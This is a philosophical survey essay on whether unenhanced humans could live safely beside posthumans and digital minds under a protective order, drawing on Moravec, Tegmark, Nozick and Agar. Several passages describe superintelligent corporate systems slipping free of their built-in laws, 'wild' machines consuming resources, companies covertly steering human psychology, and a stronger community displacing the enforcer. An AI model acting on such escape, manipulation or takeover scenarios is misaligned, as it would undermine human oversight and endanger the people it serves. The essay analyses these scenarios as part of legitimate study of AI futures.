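# Coexistence of unenhanced humans and posthumans under a protective order

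## The settlement and the decisions it requires

Political philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future ask whether unenhanced humans, who keep roughly today's abilities and lifespan, could live safely beside posthumans, whose abilities and lifespans would be far greater, and under what rules. Some posthumans might be former humans who had rebuilt their bodies and brains, and others might be minds that run on computers. No posthumans are known to exist yet, so the literature consists of proposals, thought experiments and comparisons with real minorities. The proposals are especially speculative.

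Any power strong enough to protect humanity from the dangers of radical enhancement could forbid people to become much more than human, but that would deny transformation to those who want it. If it permitted transformation, those who refused would have to live among neighbours they could not match. The settlement discussed here is meant to avoid both outcomes by giving people who remain unenhanced their own domain, guarded by a common power.

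In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to match human reasoning between 2030 and 2040, and he thought people might one day replace every part of body and brain with something better. If lawmakers banned this, some people would pursue it in secret, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" once the authorities found them. If lawmakers set no limits, transformed people with enormous power and little accountability might trample the planet, on purpose or by accident. Accidental harm deserves as much attention as deliberate harm, because a powerful enough neighbour can ruin a person without ever thinking about him.

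The dilemma would mostly disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. The essayist J. N. Nielsen, writing in 2015 for the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, finds two opposed assumptions in the debate over transhumanism: that everyone would transcend human limits if given the chance, and that no one really would, because the limits make us who we are. If the first were true, there would be nobody left to protect, and if the second were true, a ban would deprive nobody of anything they wanted. Nielsen takes the wish to live forever as his test case and calls either generalisation an obvious oversimplification. That seems right, since some people want to live as long as they can and others end their lives early. He adds that people would have to weigh each limitation on its own merits. Someone might accept two extra centuries of life but refuse a brain implant, so the population would not divide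 neatly into two camps either.

A *baseline human* is a person who has not been radically enhanced and has roughly the abilities and lifespan of humans today. A *posthuman* began as a human, or descends from one, and has abilities far beyond the present human range. A *digital mind* runs on computers, whether it was copied from a human brain or built from scratch. The *settlement* is the arrangement under which all of them live side by side. The *protected domain* is the territory, resources and self-rule that the settlement reserves for baseline humans. It must include self-rule, because without it baseline humans would be kept like animals in a zoo.

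The *protective order* is the set of common rules and the power that enforces them on every community. The *enforcer* is the institution or artificial intelligence that wields this power. The *power gap* is the difference between what posthumans and digital minds can do by force, wealth or persuasion and what baseline humans can do. The gap can grow in one of these respects without growing in the others. For example, posthumans who had permanently renounced force could still buy up the land or persuade its owners to give it up.

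The line between baseline and posthuman is still blurry. A person with a pacemaker is plainly baseline, but a person whose doctors have raised her strength and intelligence to the top of the human range is a harder case. She would count as baseline under some of the main proposals and as posthuman under others.

### Moravec: Earth for humans, space for the transformed

Under Moravec's compromise, people on Earth may perfect their biology within broad human bounds on health, appearance, strength, intelligence and longevity. Anyone who wants major growth, or conversion into a robot, must renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive absolute freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead there. Moravec even imagines that voters might let people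 do both. One copy of a person, psychologically altered to prefer staying, would remain at home while the public paid for the other copy to emigrate.

The people who stay live on a pension funded by taxes on companies that robots run. Robots take over nearly all work, human voters impose the taxes, and governments gradually lower the pension's starting age toward birth. Moravec's model is the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers already do the work he assigns to robots. "Progress in Robotics" (2000), a review by James Case, shows that Moravec kept this model in his later book *Robot* (1999). Only humans vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for extending suffrage to robots, and he counted the vote among the very few advantages that humans would retain.

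Moravec's enforcers are the same companies that pay the taxes. Each has an immensely capable planning system, but much simpler modules determine which outcomes it treats as desirable. Legislators write the law into those modules: corporate law, human rights, anti-trust provisions and the weights that settle conflicts among them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. Moravec concedes that it might sometimes find a creative interpretation of its laws, so he allows for a period of tuning. If a company still goes rogue, "police" clauses oblige law-abiding companies to suppress it together, by withholding services or by force. Anti-trust clauses make overgrown companies split into competitors. Other clauses limit the powers that a company may sell to people, so that no customer can become dangerous by buying them.

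Moravec's design is ingenious, but he also explains how it could fail. High taxes on Earth and the need for huge research projects push companies to put their laboratories in space. If a parent company then fails, its research division carries on alone, far from humans, and rarely meets a situation where its built-in laws apply. Those laws lose significance as the division redesigns itself without direction from voters. The emigrants never had any mandatory law. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". He expects the frontier they share to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", because an entity on the frontier that falls behind its neighbours is likely to become their raw material.

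Charles Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions, describes the threat to Earth. Moravec calls the product of an orphaned division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". By Platt's account, competing machines would soon convert all the local materials into more machines and use all the available solar energy.

The emigrants promised nothing when they left and were promised only severance money, so neither side breaks a promise. The orphaned companies gradually end up in conditions where their laws no longer constrain them, without ever rebelling. Moravec does suggest widening the police clauses into a planetary defence, and the space divisions of solvent companies would presumably take Earth's side. But requiring dangerous growth to happen away from Earth, which keeps Earth safe in the short run, also ensures that the fastest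 growth happens where the enforcers are weakest. This is a serious flaw in any settlement that works by exile, and better drafting of the companies' laws would not remove it.

Moravec may not have minded much whether the protection lasted. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he writes that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to protect and support them "for a while", but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. He regarded the machines as humanity's children and was content for humans to give way to them. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he went further and said that a humanity that chose to stay within its present limitations indefinitely would be a tragic failure. He designed his scheme as a comfortable retirement for humanity, so readers who want the protected domain to last have to judge it by a standard he did not accept.

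How much self-rule the retired would have is also open to doubt. Booklist (1998) described the Earth of *Robot* as a nature refuge that the Exes leave behind, and The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported Moravec's own speculation that humans might sink to the status of animals in a preserve, or pets. An extract from an earlier manuscript, which appears with Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, describes a bubble of pure computation that expands outward as fast as any warning could travel. It consumes whatever it meets, including alien biospheres, and recreates it all inside itself as simulations whose inhabitants notice no change. The extract does not mention Earth among the things absorbed, but it is hard to see what would spare it. If Earth were absorbed, the protected domain could end without its residents noticing.

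### Kurzweil and Tegmark: rights, zones and a ruler

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil pictures the year 2099, when most beings of human descent exist as software or think with the aid of neural implants. He calls the rest "mostly original substrate humans", people who still think with their native carbon-based neurons and have no implants. What he calls grandfather legislation protects their rights and acknowledges the roots of everyone else. It protects them as persons but reserves no land for them, and the enhanced majority's legal system enforces it. Kurzweil dwells on the danger of self-replicating nanotechnology getting out of control, which would threaten enhanced and unenhanced people alike. He pays little attention to the possibility that the majority might repeal the law.

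That arrangement depends heavily on gratitude. Platt's *Wired* article, in another passage held by Elon University, ends with a similar hope that the machine successors should find human activity interesting as history and will remember us as their ancestors. Perhaps they will, but people also remember their own ancestors and seldom let that decide who gets property.

The physicist Max Tegmark described a dozen possible aftermaths of superintelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017), and two of them are relevant to the settlement. In his "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligent machines coexist because all of them respect property rights. The Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories and computing facilities and no biological life. Mixed zones contain every combination of human, robot and hybrid. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms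 and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, so a person whom Moravec would have let stay on Earth might have to leave these zones. Life in them resembles life today, with less poverty and disease.

The zones exist because owners want them and because everyone, including the most powerful machines, respects property rights. No central guardian enforces the arrangement. Tegmark himself questions whether it would last, because he sees no obvious reason why beings vastly more capable than humans should go on respecting human ownership of resources they could use better. Property rights depend on enforcement, and here the enforcers are in effect the parties those rights are meant to restrain.

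Tegmark's benevolent dictator is the opposite design. A single superintelligence governs an Earth with sectors for different ways of life, such as a religious sector and a traditional one. Universal rules forbid people to harm others, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector also has local rules that reflect its residents' morality, and residents who dislike them may move. Surveillance is nearly total. Tegmark worries that the residents, however comfortable, would have no say over the course of their society and that some would find such a life empty, though he does not expect a revolt to bring the system down.

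### Five decisions and two tests

The proposals differ less in spirit than in what they leave out, and between them they show what a designer has to settle.

1. *Rules.* Which rules bind everybody, and which may a community make for itself? Tegmark's dictator has a short universal list, and Moravec has an elaborate one for Earth and none for space. The fullest model is the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework, in which many communities each live by their own ideal and none may impose it.
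2. *Claims.* Do posthumans or digital minds have moral claims as strong as a human's, or stronger? Moravec had few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. If he was wrong about that, his whole pension scheme rests on an injustice.
3. *Shares.* Who gets which resources and how many votes? The question sharpens when one side can copy itself, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have worked on divisions that might satisfy both sides.
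4. *Borders.* Which technologies may enter the protected domain, who may leave or come back, and what do children born inside it get to choose? Persuasion crosses borders more easily than robots do.
5. *Enforcer.* Who upholds the order, and how reliable must that party be? So far the candidates are the taxed companies, the enhanced majority's courts, the property owners at large and a single machine.

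A set of answers then has to hold up in two cases. In the first, the stronger side accepts the settlement while it still has reason to, becomes much stronger, and takes back what it gave. In the second, everyone keeps every rule and the baseline humans are slowly displaced anyway. Moravec describes how this second case could happen, without quite calling it a danger. In his account, communities that tax the robot companies too heavily drive them away, so the pension can never exceed what the companies will tolerate. The companies, trying to please their customers, also build ever more accurate models of human psychology and learn to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

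Both tests concern stability, which in this literature can mean either that nobody wants to leave an arrangement or that nobody can overturn it. Kurzweil's grandfather laws are stable only in the first sense, because the majority wants to keep them, and they would fail as soon as the majority changed its mind. Tegmark's dictator is secure in the second sense, whether or not his subjects are content. Moravec hoped to combine the two on Earth, with machines that want to obey and police clauses for any that do not, but he had neither means of restraining the Exes.

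Contentment is weaker evidence than it looks. A review of *Robot* in Analog (1999) gives one reason, which is that idle bliss does not last, and some people tire of it, give up their humanity and leave for deep space. Each departure removes a dissatisfied person, so the domain would look increasingly contented while its most restless members strengthened the posthuman side. Those who remain might want to stay because the companies had steered them to, and Moravec's stay-at-home copies would want to stay because somebody had altered them.

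An order imposed by force has the opposite defect, because if nobody can overturn it, its mistakes last along with its protections. If the dictator's universal rules turned out to be wrong, residents could not escape them by moving to another sector.

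## Setting the common rules: Nozick's framework for utopia

A mistaken universal rule does less harm in a society with few universal rules. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, builds his framework for separate communities roughly on that principle. He equates the framework's common institutions with the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else.

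Nozick had kibbutzim, ashrams and communes in mind, and he barely considered posthumans. In one footnote he imagines a "genetic supermarket" where prospective parents order the traits they want, within certain moral limits. He likes the idea because no central authority would decide what future people are like. In another footnote, about utopian writers who want to mould the young, he presumes that the inhabitants of a utopia would differ from us only modestly. Applying his framework to posthumans therefore extends it well beyond the cases he considered, and some parts of it apply better than others.

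### Worlds made by imagination

Utopia ought to be the best possible world for each person in it, but people disagree about which world is best. Nozick addresses this with a thought experiment. Suppose a person can create any world she likes, inhabitants included, by imagining it. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power, so he can stay or imagine a world of his own and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can leave it too. Nozick asks whether any world would keep its population as people go on creating and abandoning worlds.

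He calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants are free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some of them are not. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another association that he would rather live in and that he believes would last. Without the condition about lasting, everyone would leave for a world whose other inhabitants waited on him, even though those inhabitants would leave as soon as they could imagine something better.

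By "rational" he means having whatever properties give human beings their full rights, so posthumans and digital minds would count if they had those properties. (He also wrote about beings above us, which bears on whether posthumans would have stronger claims than ours.)

Nozick puts one restriction on the worlds people may imagine. Nobody may create people who are bound to prefer the world made for them, whether by stipulating the preference or by giving them a past that the creator knows will produce it. Otherwise a creator could fill his world with contented slaves and it would still pass the test. The restriction would rule out the copies that Moravec proposed to alter so that they would be happy to stay on Earth.

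An association is not stable if every member of some smaller group within it would be better off in an association of that group alone, because the group would secede. The outcome of a stable association is therefore in what economists call the *core*, the set of outcomes that no such group can improve on for itself. An association ruled by an absolute monarch cannot be stable, because his subjects would all do better in the same world without him.

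A mixed society of baseline humans and posthumans has to pass this test too. If each posthuman would do better in a society of only posthumans, the mixed society will break up, even without hostility on either side. Moravec's pension, which pays retired humans far more than they contribute, looks fragile by this standard.

### What a member can expect to receive

The most important application for baseline humans is the one where *S* contains everybody except a single person. The others will keep him, or admit him if he is a newcomer, only if they do not lose by it. Nozick assumes for the moment that a group's interests can be represented by one utility function *U* and writes the condition as

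*U*(admitting him) ≥ *U*(excluding him).

This sets a ceiling. No association will give a person something worth more to its members than his presence is worth to them.

Nozick then argues that the person need not accept less than the ceiling. If one association offers less than it would gain from him, another will offer a little more, and a third will outbid the second. The associations cannot collude to keep the offers low, because he can always imagine another bidder. The chapter therefore claims that in every stable association each person receives exactly his marginal contribution, the difference his presence makes to the others.

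Nozick's limit on what a community will offer a member applies fairly well to the real world, since real communities seldom admit people at a loss unless they want to. The competition between communities for members is a poor fit, because there might be only a handful of posthuman communities, and they could easily agree on what to offer.

Nozick calls the argument intuitive and gives no formal proof. He does not claim to have shown that stable associations exist. If a community of *n* members produces a total utility of *n*² and divides it equally, each member gets *n*, so everyone does better in a larger community. People then keep leaving for larger communities, and no finite community is stable. Posthumans who gained from every additional mind they linked to might live under something like this rule, and their communities would keep growing.

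Suppose a baseline human produces 10 units in a community of his equals, and his presence in a posthuman community would add 1. The posthumans will offer him at most 1, so he stays with his equals and keeps his 10. Nobody has wronged him, and the posthumans need not dislike him.

If the power gap widens until he would add only a hundredth of a unit to a posthuman community, or less than nothing because his neighbours would have to be careful not to injure him, the posthumans' offer shrinks to match. He can still fall back on the 10 he gets from the separate community as long as it keeps its land, its people and its safety, but growing posthuman wealth does not by itself raise that yield. If posthumans bought up the water, or if the ablest residents left to be transformed, the yield might drop to 3, and he would have to live on that. When the gap was small, he could have responded to a decline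 at home by joining the posthumans on decent terms. Once the gap is large, he no longer has that alternative and depends entirely on the protection of the domain.

The chapter contains some reasons to think this too gloomy. A community may unanimously adopt another principle of distribution, such as equal shares, and its members may make gifts. Nozick also distinguishes between what a person *takes* from a community, which is what its members give up for him, and what he *gets*, which is what membership is worth to him. Only what he takes has to stay under the ceiling. A posthuman community might give the man in the example a medical treatment that requires its members to give up 0.5 and is worth 50 to him. He would then have good reason to join, even though he adds only 1. As posthumans grew richer, they would give up little to provide nearly everything a baseline human wants, so this exception,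 probably the most hopeful part of the model, would matter more as the gap widened.

Still, he would be relying on their willingness. A principle of equal shares lasts only while everyone accepts it, because dissenters can leave to join people who agree with them. Nozick also expects that people would rather have companions with diverse talents equal to their own than be "the only shining light" among less talented people. If posthumans share that preference, they will mostly choose one another.

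Under Nozick's theory, baseline humans may insist that posthumans leave them and their property alone, but they have no claim on what posthumans produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes the rights at the base of his theory as negative, meaning that they forbid people to treat a person in certain ways but do not oblige anyone to provide for him.

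### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick lists four ways in which reality departs from the model. People cannot create the companions they want. Communities impinge on one another, which raises problems of defence and of settling disputes, whereas in the model one association affects another only by drawing away its members. Learning about other communities and moving to them takes resources. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick also warns that when some of the ideal conditions cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not always best, and a society closer to the model can turn out worse than one further from it.

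Nozick's first argument for having many communities is that people differ. He lists several dozen people, including Moses, Picasso and Frank Sinatra, and asks the reader to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. The argument is stronger if some people on the list live for ten thousand years, because they would differ even more from the others.

Nozick also doubts that anybody could design the best society by thinking alone, even if one kind were best for everyone. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which people try out many communities and abandon or amend the ones they dislike. Later generations can revive a discarded pattern if conditions change. The filter works less well for radical enhancement because a person who regrets becoming posthuman may be unable to change back, whereas someone who dislikes life on a commune can leave. The number of people who stay posthuman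 would then be poor evidence of how many are glad they changed.

The framework allows communities to be much stricter than the state that protects them. For example, a community may limit which books circulate or refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing, but the state may do neither. By the same reasoning, a baseline community could ban brain implants or advanced artificial intelligence within its borders while the protective order left both legal elsewhere, and a protected domain could hardly remain baseline without this freedom.

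Nozick has to explain why a community may impose rules that a nation may not. He answers that people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid whatever offends them, and that such a community can own its land jointly and set the terms for living on it. Citizens of a nation do not own its land jointly. They could get the same result if they all agreed to impose the same rule on their separate plots, but he expects such an agreement to fail because outsiders can always tempt somebody to defect.

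If each baseline family in the domain holds its own plot, posthumans need only find one family willing to sell, so joint title is much safer. But by Nozick's test, a domain with millions of inhabitants looks more like a nation than a face-to-face community, and a nation may not impose such rules. He admits that he is unsure how to resolve even the intermediate case of a village whose residents want to regulate its public streets. A designer could divide the domain into many small communities, each owning its own land, or give the domain powers that Nozick would deny to a state. Dividing it would stay closer to his theory, but posthumans might find it easier to buy out small communities one at a time.

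Communities also change, and people who have settled in one cannot easily leave when it does. Suppose a town of baseline humans admits a few enhanced residents, who eventually become the majority and rewrite its rules. Nozick suggests that people joining a community should insist on a contract that requires it to compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure. They could use the money to move. This remedy is sensible as long as another baseline community still exists.

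Nozick sorts utopians by what they want for other people. An *existential* utopian wants her kind of community to exist for those who choose it. A *missionary* hopes to persuade everyone to adopt it but will not force them. An *imperialist* is willing to use force. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly and missionaries can accept it, but imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

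Both sides of the settlement could include imperialists, such as a posthuman who wants to upgrade every baseline human for their own good or a baseline human who wants to ban transformation everywhere. Missionaries cause a subtler problem, because Nozick relies on a clear difference between persuading and forcing, and a large enough gap in persuasive ability would blur it.

Several critics have objected that the framework is not neutral because it outlaws imperialist communities. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, replies that it outlaws only imperialist behaviour. People who believe that everyone should live as they do may keep that belief and run a community by their own principles, so long as they leave outsiders alone. He also argues that the ban needs no moral premise, because if utopia has to be best for each person, nobody can be forced into a community they do not want.

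Bader's reply seems right as a reading of the text, but it puts a heavier burden on the enforcer. A posthuman community that openly intended to absorb the protected domain would break no rule until it acted. If the community was gaining strength quickly, the enforcer might have only a short time after the first unlawful act before it could no longer respond effectively.

### People who never accepted the enforcer

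Some unenhanced humans would say that they never agreed to the common rules. Nozick discusses people in a similar position in Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He starts from a condition with no state, in which people hire protective associations to defend their rights and one association comes to dominate each territory. A few people, whom he calls independents, hire nobody and enforce their rights themselves.

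The dominant association claims no right that independents lack. It holds that anyone may resist an unreliable or unfair method of judging and punishing, and it applies this principle when an independent tries to punish one of its clients. Even if the independent thinks their own method is fair, the association's opinion prevails because it is the strongest party. Nozick denies that might makes right but accepts that it determines which prohibitions people actually enforce.

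The prohibition leaves independents exposed, since they can no longer credibly threaten a client who wrongs them. It also restrains some people who would never have punished anyone unjustly. Nozick concludes that those who benefit from the prohibition must compensate the independents for the disadvantage. The cheapest compensation is usually protection, so the association defends independents against its own clients.

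Nozick limits the compensation owed with an analogy. People who forbid an epileptic to drive need not pay all his taxi fares, only the amount by which they exceed the cost of using his own car. Likewise, an independent who can afford it must pay part of the cost of his protection, and the association makes up the difference for anyone who cannot.

In the settlement, posthumans would be the main clients, and baseline humans who refused to accept the enforcer would be the independents. The posthumans would owe them a basic protection policy, free or at a reduced price. This result is valuable because it protects people who never consented to the order, without treating their silence as consent.

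However, the policy covers only wrongs committed by the association's own clients. Moravec's emigrants to space, who live under no law, would not be clients, so the enforcer would be free to defend the Earth against them but would not owe anyone that defence. The policy also provides no land or income. Nozick concedes, too, that the clients might not pay. He assumes that people will generally do what morality requires, but says he would feel more confident if he could also point to an incentive.

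A more serious problem is missing from Nozick's examples, because the independents in them are about as strong as anyone else. The association forbids self-help because self-help endangers its clients, and it owes independents compensation for the prohibition. A baseline human with a rifle endangers other baseline humans but might pose no danger to an advanced posthuman. In that case the association has no ground for prohibiting his self-help, and without a prohibition it owes him nothing. If it prohibited self-help anyway, it would be taking away a defence that was already worthless, so it would owe him little compensation.

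So the argument supports generous protection while baseline humans can still do serious damage, but less as the power gap grows. Weak people have the same right as strong ones not to be attacked, as a defender of Nozick could reply, but this negative right does not oblige anybody to pay for guards. Baseline humans relying on the principle of compensation would do well to settle the terms early, and they would need some other reason for posthumans to keep paying.

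### What the framework leaves out

Nozick claims that two independent arguments, one from individual rights and the other from utopia, lead to the same minimal state. *E pluribus plurum*, by the political theorist Kukathas (2012), opens with this convergence. Kukathas plays on Nozick's heading for Part I, "How to Back into a State without Really Trying", in a critical subtitle about failing to reach utopia "in spite of really trying".

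Bader finds that the utopian argument establishes less than Nozick claims. If it fails, only the rights argument is left to support the minimal state, and unenhanced humans lose the assurance that people who reject Nozick's theory of rights would still have a reason to accept his framework.

His first criticism is that stability is no longer evidence of a good society once moving is hard or somebody uses force. In the imagined worlds anyone can leave easily, so people who stay must like where they are. Real people also stay because they cannot afford to go, because each is waiting for the others to move first, or because they wrongly believe that a better community would collapse.

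Leaving a protected domain might require an irreversible operation on the brain. A low rate of departure could then mean that residents are content, or that many are miserable but stay to avoid the operation. Easy exit can also hide discontent, because the discontented leave, as happens in Moravec's scheme.

Bader also observes that the framework lets people choose their community but not the framework itself. It can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not everyone's preferences about how other people live or which common institutions there should be, because those preferences conflict.

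A baseline human can therefore live among other baseline humans if he wants to, but he cannot have a world without posthumans. Someone who would tolerate posthuman neighbours but objects to having an artificial intelligence as enforcer cannot get what he wants either. Bader does not regard this as a special defect of the minimal state, since any framework is imposed on people who would prefer another, and he seems to be right. But it means that baseline humans need a voice when the parties write the common rules, because being free to choose a community afterwards will not help them change those rules.

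Another criticism is that the framework need not be the minimal state. The argument shows at most that a more extensive state would rule out some communities that people might want. It gives no reason to reject a state that does even less. It also contains no theory of property, although the enforcer is supposed to protect each community's assets. Bader adds that a more active state might sometimes bring people closer to the lives they want, for example by reducing the cost of moving.

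Designers of a settlement could keep Nozick's structure of separate communities and still let the protective order pay for relocation or hold land in trust. Nozick would have ruled out both measures if taxes funded them, but his model neither requires nor forbids them, so the designers would have to defend them on other grounds.

Bader also finds that the utopian argument does not prohibit killing. Stability requires only that the people who now exist are in communities they would not want to leave, so a ruler could achieve it by killing or brainwashing everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick forbids creators to design contented inhabitants in the imagined worlds, but the structural test for real communities does not depend on how people acquired their preferences.

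The same test could even support compulsion. If a community cannot survive without one member who would rather live elsewhere, forcing him to stay gives many people the life they want and denies it to only one. People in a protected domain that was running short of doctors would be tempted to use that argument to keep the remaining doctors from leaving.

Nozick's theory of rights does forbid these things. It treats rights as *side constraints*, which nobody may violate even to produce a better overall result. The protective order would therefore have to state its prohibitions on killing people, altering their minds without their consent and holding them captive as rules in their own right, because they would not follow from everybody being content.

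Even rights do not protect people from their own agreements. Nozick thinks that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. He accepts that a whole generation might contract its way out of the framework, which would then stop operating until the next generation came of age. Baseline humans could give up their domain in the same way, for a price that seemed generous when they signed. Bader points out that the utopian argument and the theory of rights conflict here. Under the theory of rights, a community may hold a person to his promise to stay even if he comes to hate living there, but under the utopian argument he is trapped. Whoever designs a settlement has to choose between the two, and the choice will affect people's ability to leave and the position of children born in the domain.

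### An enforcer stronger than any community

Stability in Nozick's sense depends only on what an association's members want. His model does not need to cover the threat of outsiders destroying an association, because imagined worlds cannot invade one another. In the real world, he assigns that problem to a central authority, whose main job is to stop communities from seizing other communities' people or assets. The authority also settles disputes that the parties cannot resolve peacefully and upholds the right to leave.

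The authority has to be stronger than any community it might need to restrain. Nozick sees that so much power needs controls and calls the problem difficult and important, but he sets it aside because he has nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances. That was reasonable for a philosopher writing about communes in the 1970s, but that literature deals with human officials and armies. A settlement with posthumans would need controls that still worked when the parties differed enormously in ability.

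Nozick supplies a standard for judging such controls. Early in the chapter, he says that checks and balances reflect a wish to limit the damage bad rulers can do. He says that a society that designs its institutions for the best possible outcome is "headed for a fall". By that standard, unenhanced humans should ask what happens to them if the enforcer weakens or if one of the communities grows more powerful than the enforcer.

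Part I suggests, uncomfortably, that a posthuman community could lawfully become the enforcer. The dominant association holds its position because of its strength and the number of its clients, and rivals are free to compete for both. If a posthuman community became stronger than the existing enforcer and most people hired it for their protection, it would become the dominant association. It would then decide which procedures counted as reliable and how much protection the baseline humans were owed.

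## Settling whether posthumans would have stronger moral claims

Whoever enforces the order has to decide what posthumans owe the baseline humans living in the protected domain. If the residents hold the domain by right, posthumans would wrong them by taking it back, but if posthumans grant it as a favour, they could withdraw it without injustice. Which is true depends partly on *moral status*, meaning how much a being counts in its own right compared with other beings.

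Nozick takes up the question in his discussion of animals in chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He distinguishes three levels of moral status. Nobody may sacrifice a being at the top level for anyone else's sake. Others may sacrifice a being at the middle level only for the sake of beings above it, and a being at the bottom level even for the sake of its equals. Most people put animals at the bottom and humans at the top, but Nozick suggests that humans might belong in the middle.

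Human experience could not have revealed the mistake, because the top and middle levels forbid the same acts as long as humans never meet anyone above them. Our conviction that nobody may sacrifice a person therefore supports both levels equally well. Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more, which they cannot explain to us. Once mature, they claim to see that they may sacrifice us. Nozick leaves open whether they would be right, but points out that a later stage is not always better, since senility also comes after maturity.

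If humans do belong in the middle, a border would keep them as safe as if they were inviolable, as long as posthumans had no use for the domain inside it. Once posthumans found a use for it, its residents would lose that safety without anyone acting wrongly.

### Whether personhood is the highest status

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that personhood is probably the highest moral status. He defines a person as a being that can reason about what to do, answer to others for its conduct and hold them to account. Agar (2012), who disagrees with Buchanan, explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan treats this capacity as a threshold. Someone who has crossed it gains no further status by reasoning better, which is why we treat quick and slow adults as moral equals. Giving a sheep a human mind would therefore raise its status, but a human given a far better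 mind would only be an enhanced person, with the same status as before.

Buchanan thinks the capacity to reason matters because it changes how one may treat those who have it. One can reason with a person instead of manipulating her, and one can blame her for what she does, but neither makes sense with a sheep. It is hard to see what comparable change would follow from reasoning even better. Buchanan concedes that this might be a failure of imagination, but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until somebody describes the threshold for it.

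If he is right, the settlement needs only one class of persons. Posthumans and sufficiently capable digital minds would belong to it alongside baseline humans, and all would have the same right not to be killed, enslaved or forcibly altered. Baseline humans would still need a separate argument for their claim to land, because equal status does not determine who owns what.

Agar thinks that a higher moral status than ours is possible. He calls a being that has it a *post-person* and calls the rest of us *mere persons*. A posthuman need not be a post-person, since someone's abilities might grow enormously without any change in status. Agar follows the philosopher Thomas Douglas in distinguishing two kinds of threshold. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in ability raises status, whereas beyond a weak one a large enough improvement might, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares a weak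 threshold to the entry standard for the intermediate class at a language school that also has introductory and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but any of them who improved enough would move up. If the whole range of human reasoning falls within one class, the present equality of persons is consistent with a weak threshold as well as a strong one.

A higher status would also have to give more protection than persons already have, which seems impossible if nobody may ever sacrifice a person. Agar draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who denies that this protection is absolute. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If saving ten thousand people would justify killing one innocent human, it could still be wrong to kill a post-person to save the same ten thousand.

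Buchanan also demands a description of the threshold that separates a higher moral status from ours. Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to give one. If crossing the threshold requires a certain kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have crossed. He proposes that we defer to beings who think better than we do, much as he accepts that 0.99 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians say so. He expects such beings to recognise a higher status. He reasons that rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more, so the unlimited range of possible minds above ours probably contains another step.

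A defender of Buchanan might reasonably answer that this induction is weak. The step from a rock to a sheep goes from not counting at all to counting, which leaves only one observed step between beings that count. Deference is also risky because posthumans ruling on their own moral status would have a stake in the answer, whereas mathematicians gain nothing when a student accepts their proof. Agar assumes that posthumans would be sincere, but sincere people have often overrated their own importance, and unenhanced humans could not check the reasoning. A careful designer would fix the residents' rights in advance and give no legal force to later declarations about who has higher moral status.

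Buchanan's theory may not protect unenhanced humans even if its premises are accepted. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than Agar and argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to ranking the radically enhanced above everyone else. It accepts that this would give the unenhanced a self-interested reason to worry about being sacrificed, and looks for measures that people could adopt now.

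### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar assumes an orderly transition, after which post-persons treat mere persons exactly as mere persons deserve. He argues that even then, mere persons would be in danger, because they would deserve less protection than they do now.

Emergencies like the one at the nuclear plant are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls *supreme opportunities*, in which a sacrifice would secure a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. We do not accept such sacrifices among persons, and strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, however valuable the results would be. Agar suggests that persons might have this immunity because they are capable of practical reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons appeared, or because nobody outranks them, in which case they would lose it. He favours the second explanation because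 people already permit sacrifices across other gaps in status. They feed carrots to rabbits and run lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons who fell ill might find that humans, as their close relatives, made the best experimental subjects.

Agar also doubts that mere persons would get enough in return. Monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, but people would object fiercely to a doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the resulting therapy. By analogy, post-persons would help mere persons only after meeting all their own needs. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and Agar thinks that even a moderate probability of such harm to mere persons makes it wrong to create them.

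His conclusion requires a ceiling on cognitive enhancement that applies everywhere. He holds that nobody below the threshold can describe it, so a regulator could not set the ceiling just below the threshold, and the only level that looks safe is the top of the present human range. By this reasoning, Moravec's emigrants to space would be dangerous wherever they lived, so the argument supports the general ban that the settlement was meant to avoid.

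If post-persons came to exist anyway, baseline humans could blame whoever created them, but on Agar's view they could not complain about post-persons who justifiably sacrificed them. Respecting the protected domain would then be a favour, unless something other than moral status made it a duty. A promise might do that. People who planned to transform themselves could commit to the settlement while they and the other parties were still equals, and it is not obvious that gaining a higher moral status would release them from it. Agar does not consider this possibility.

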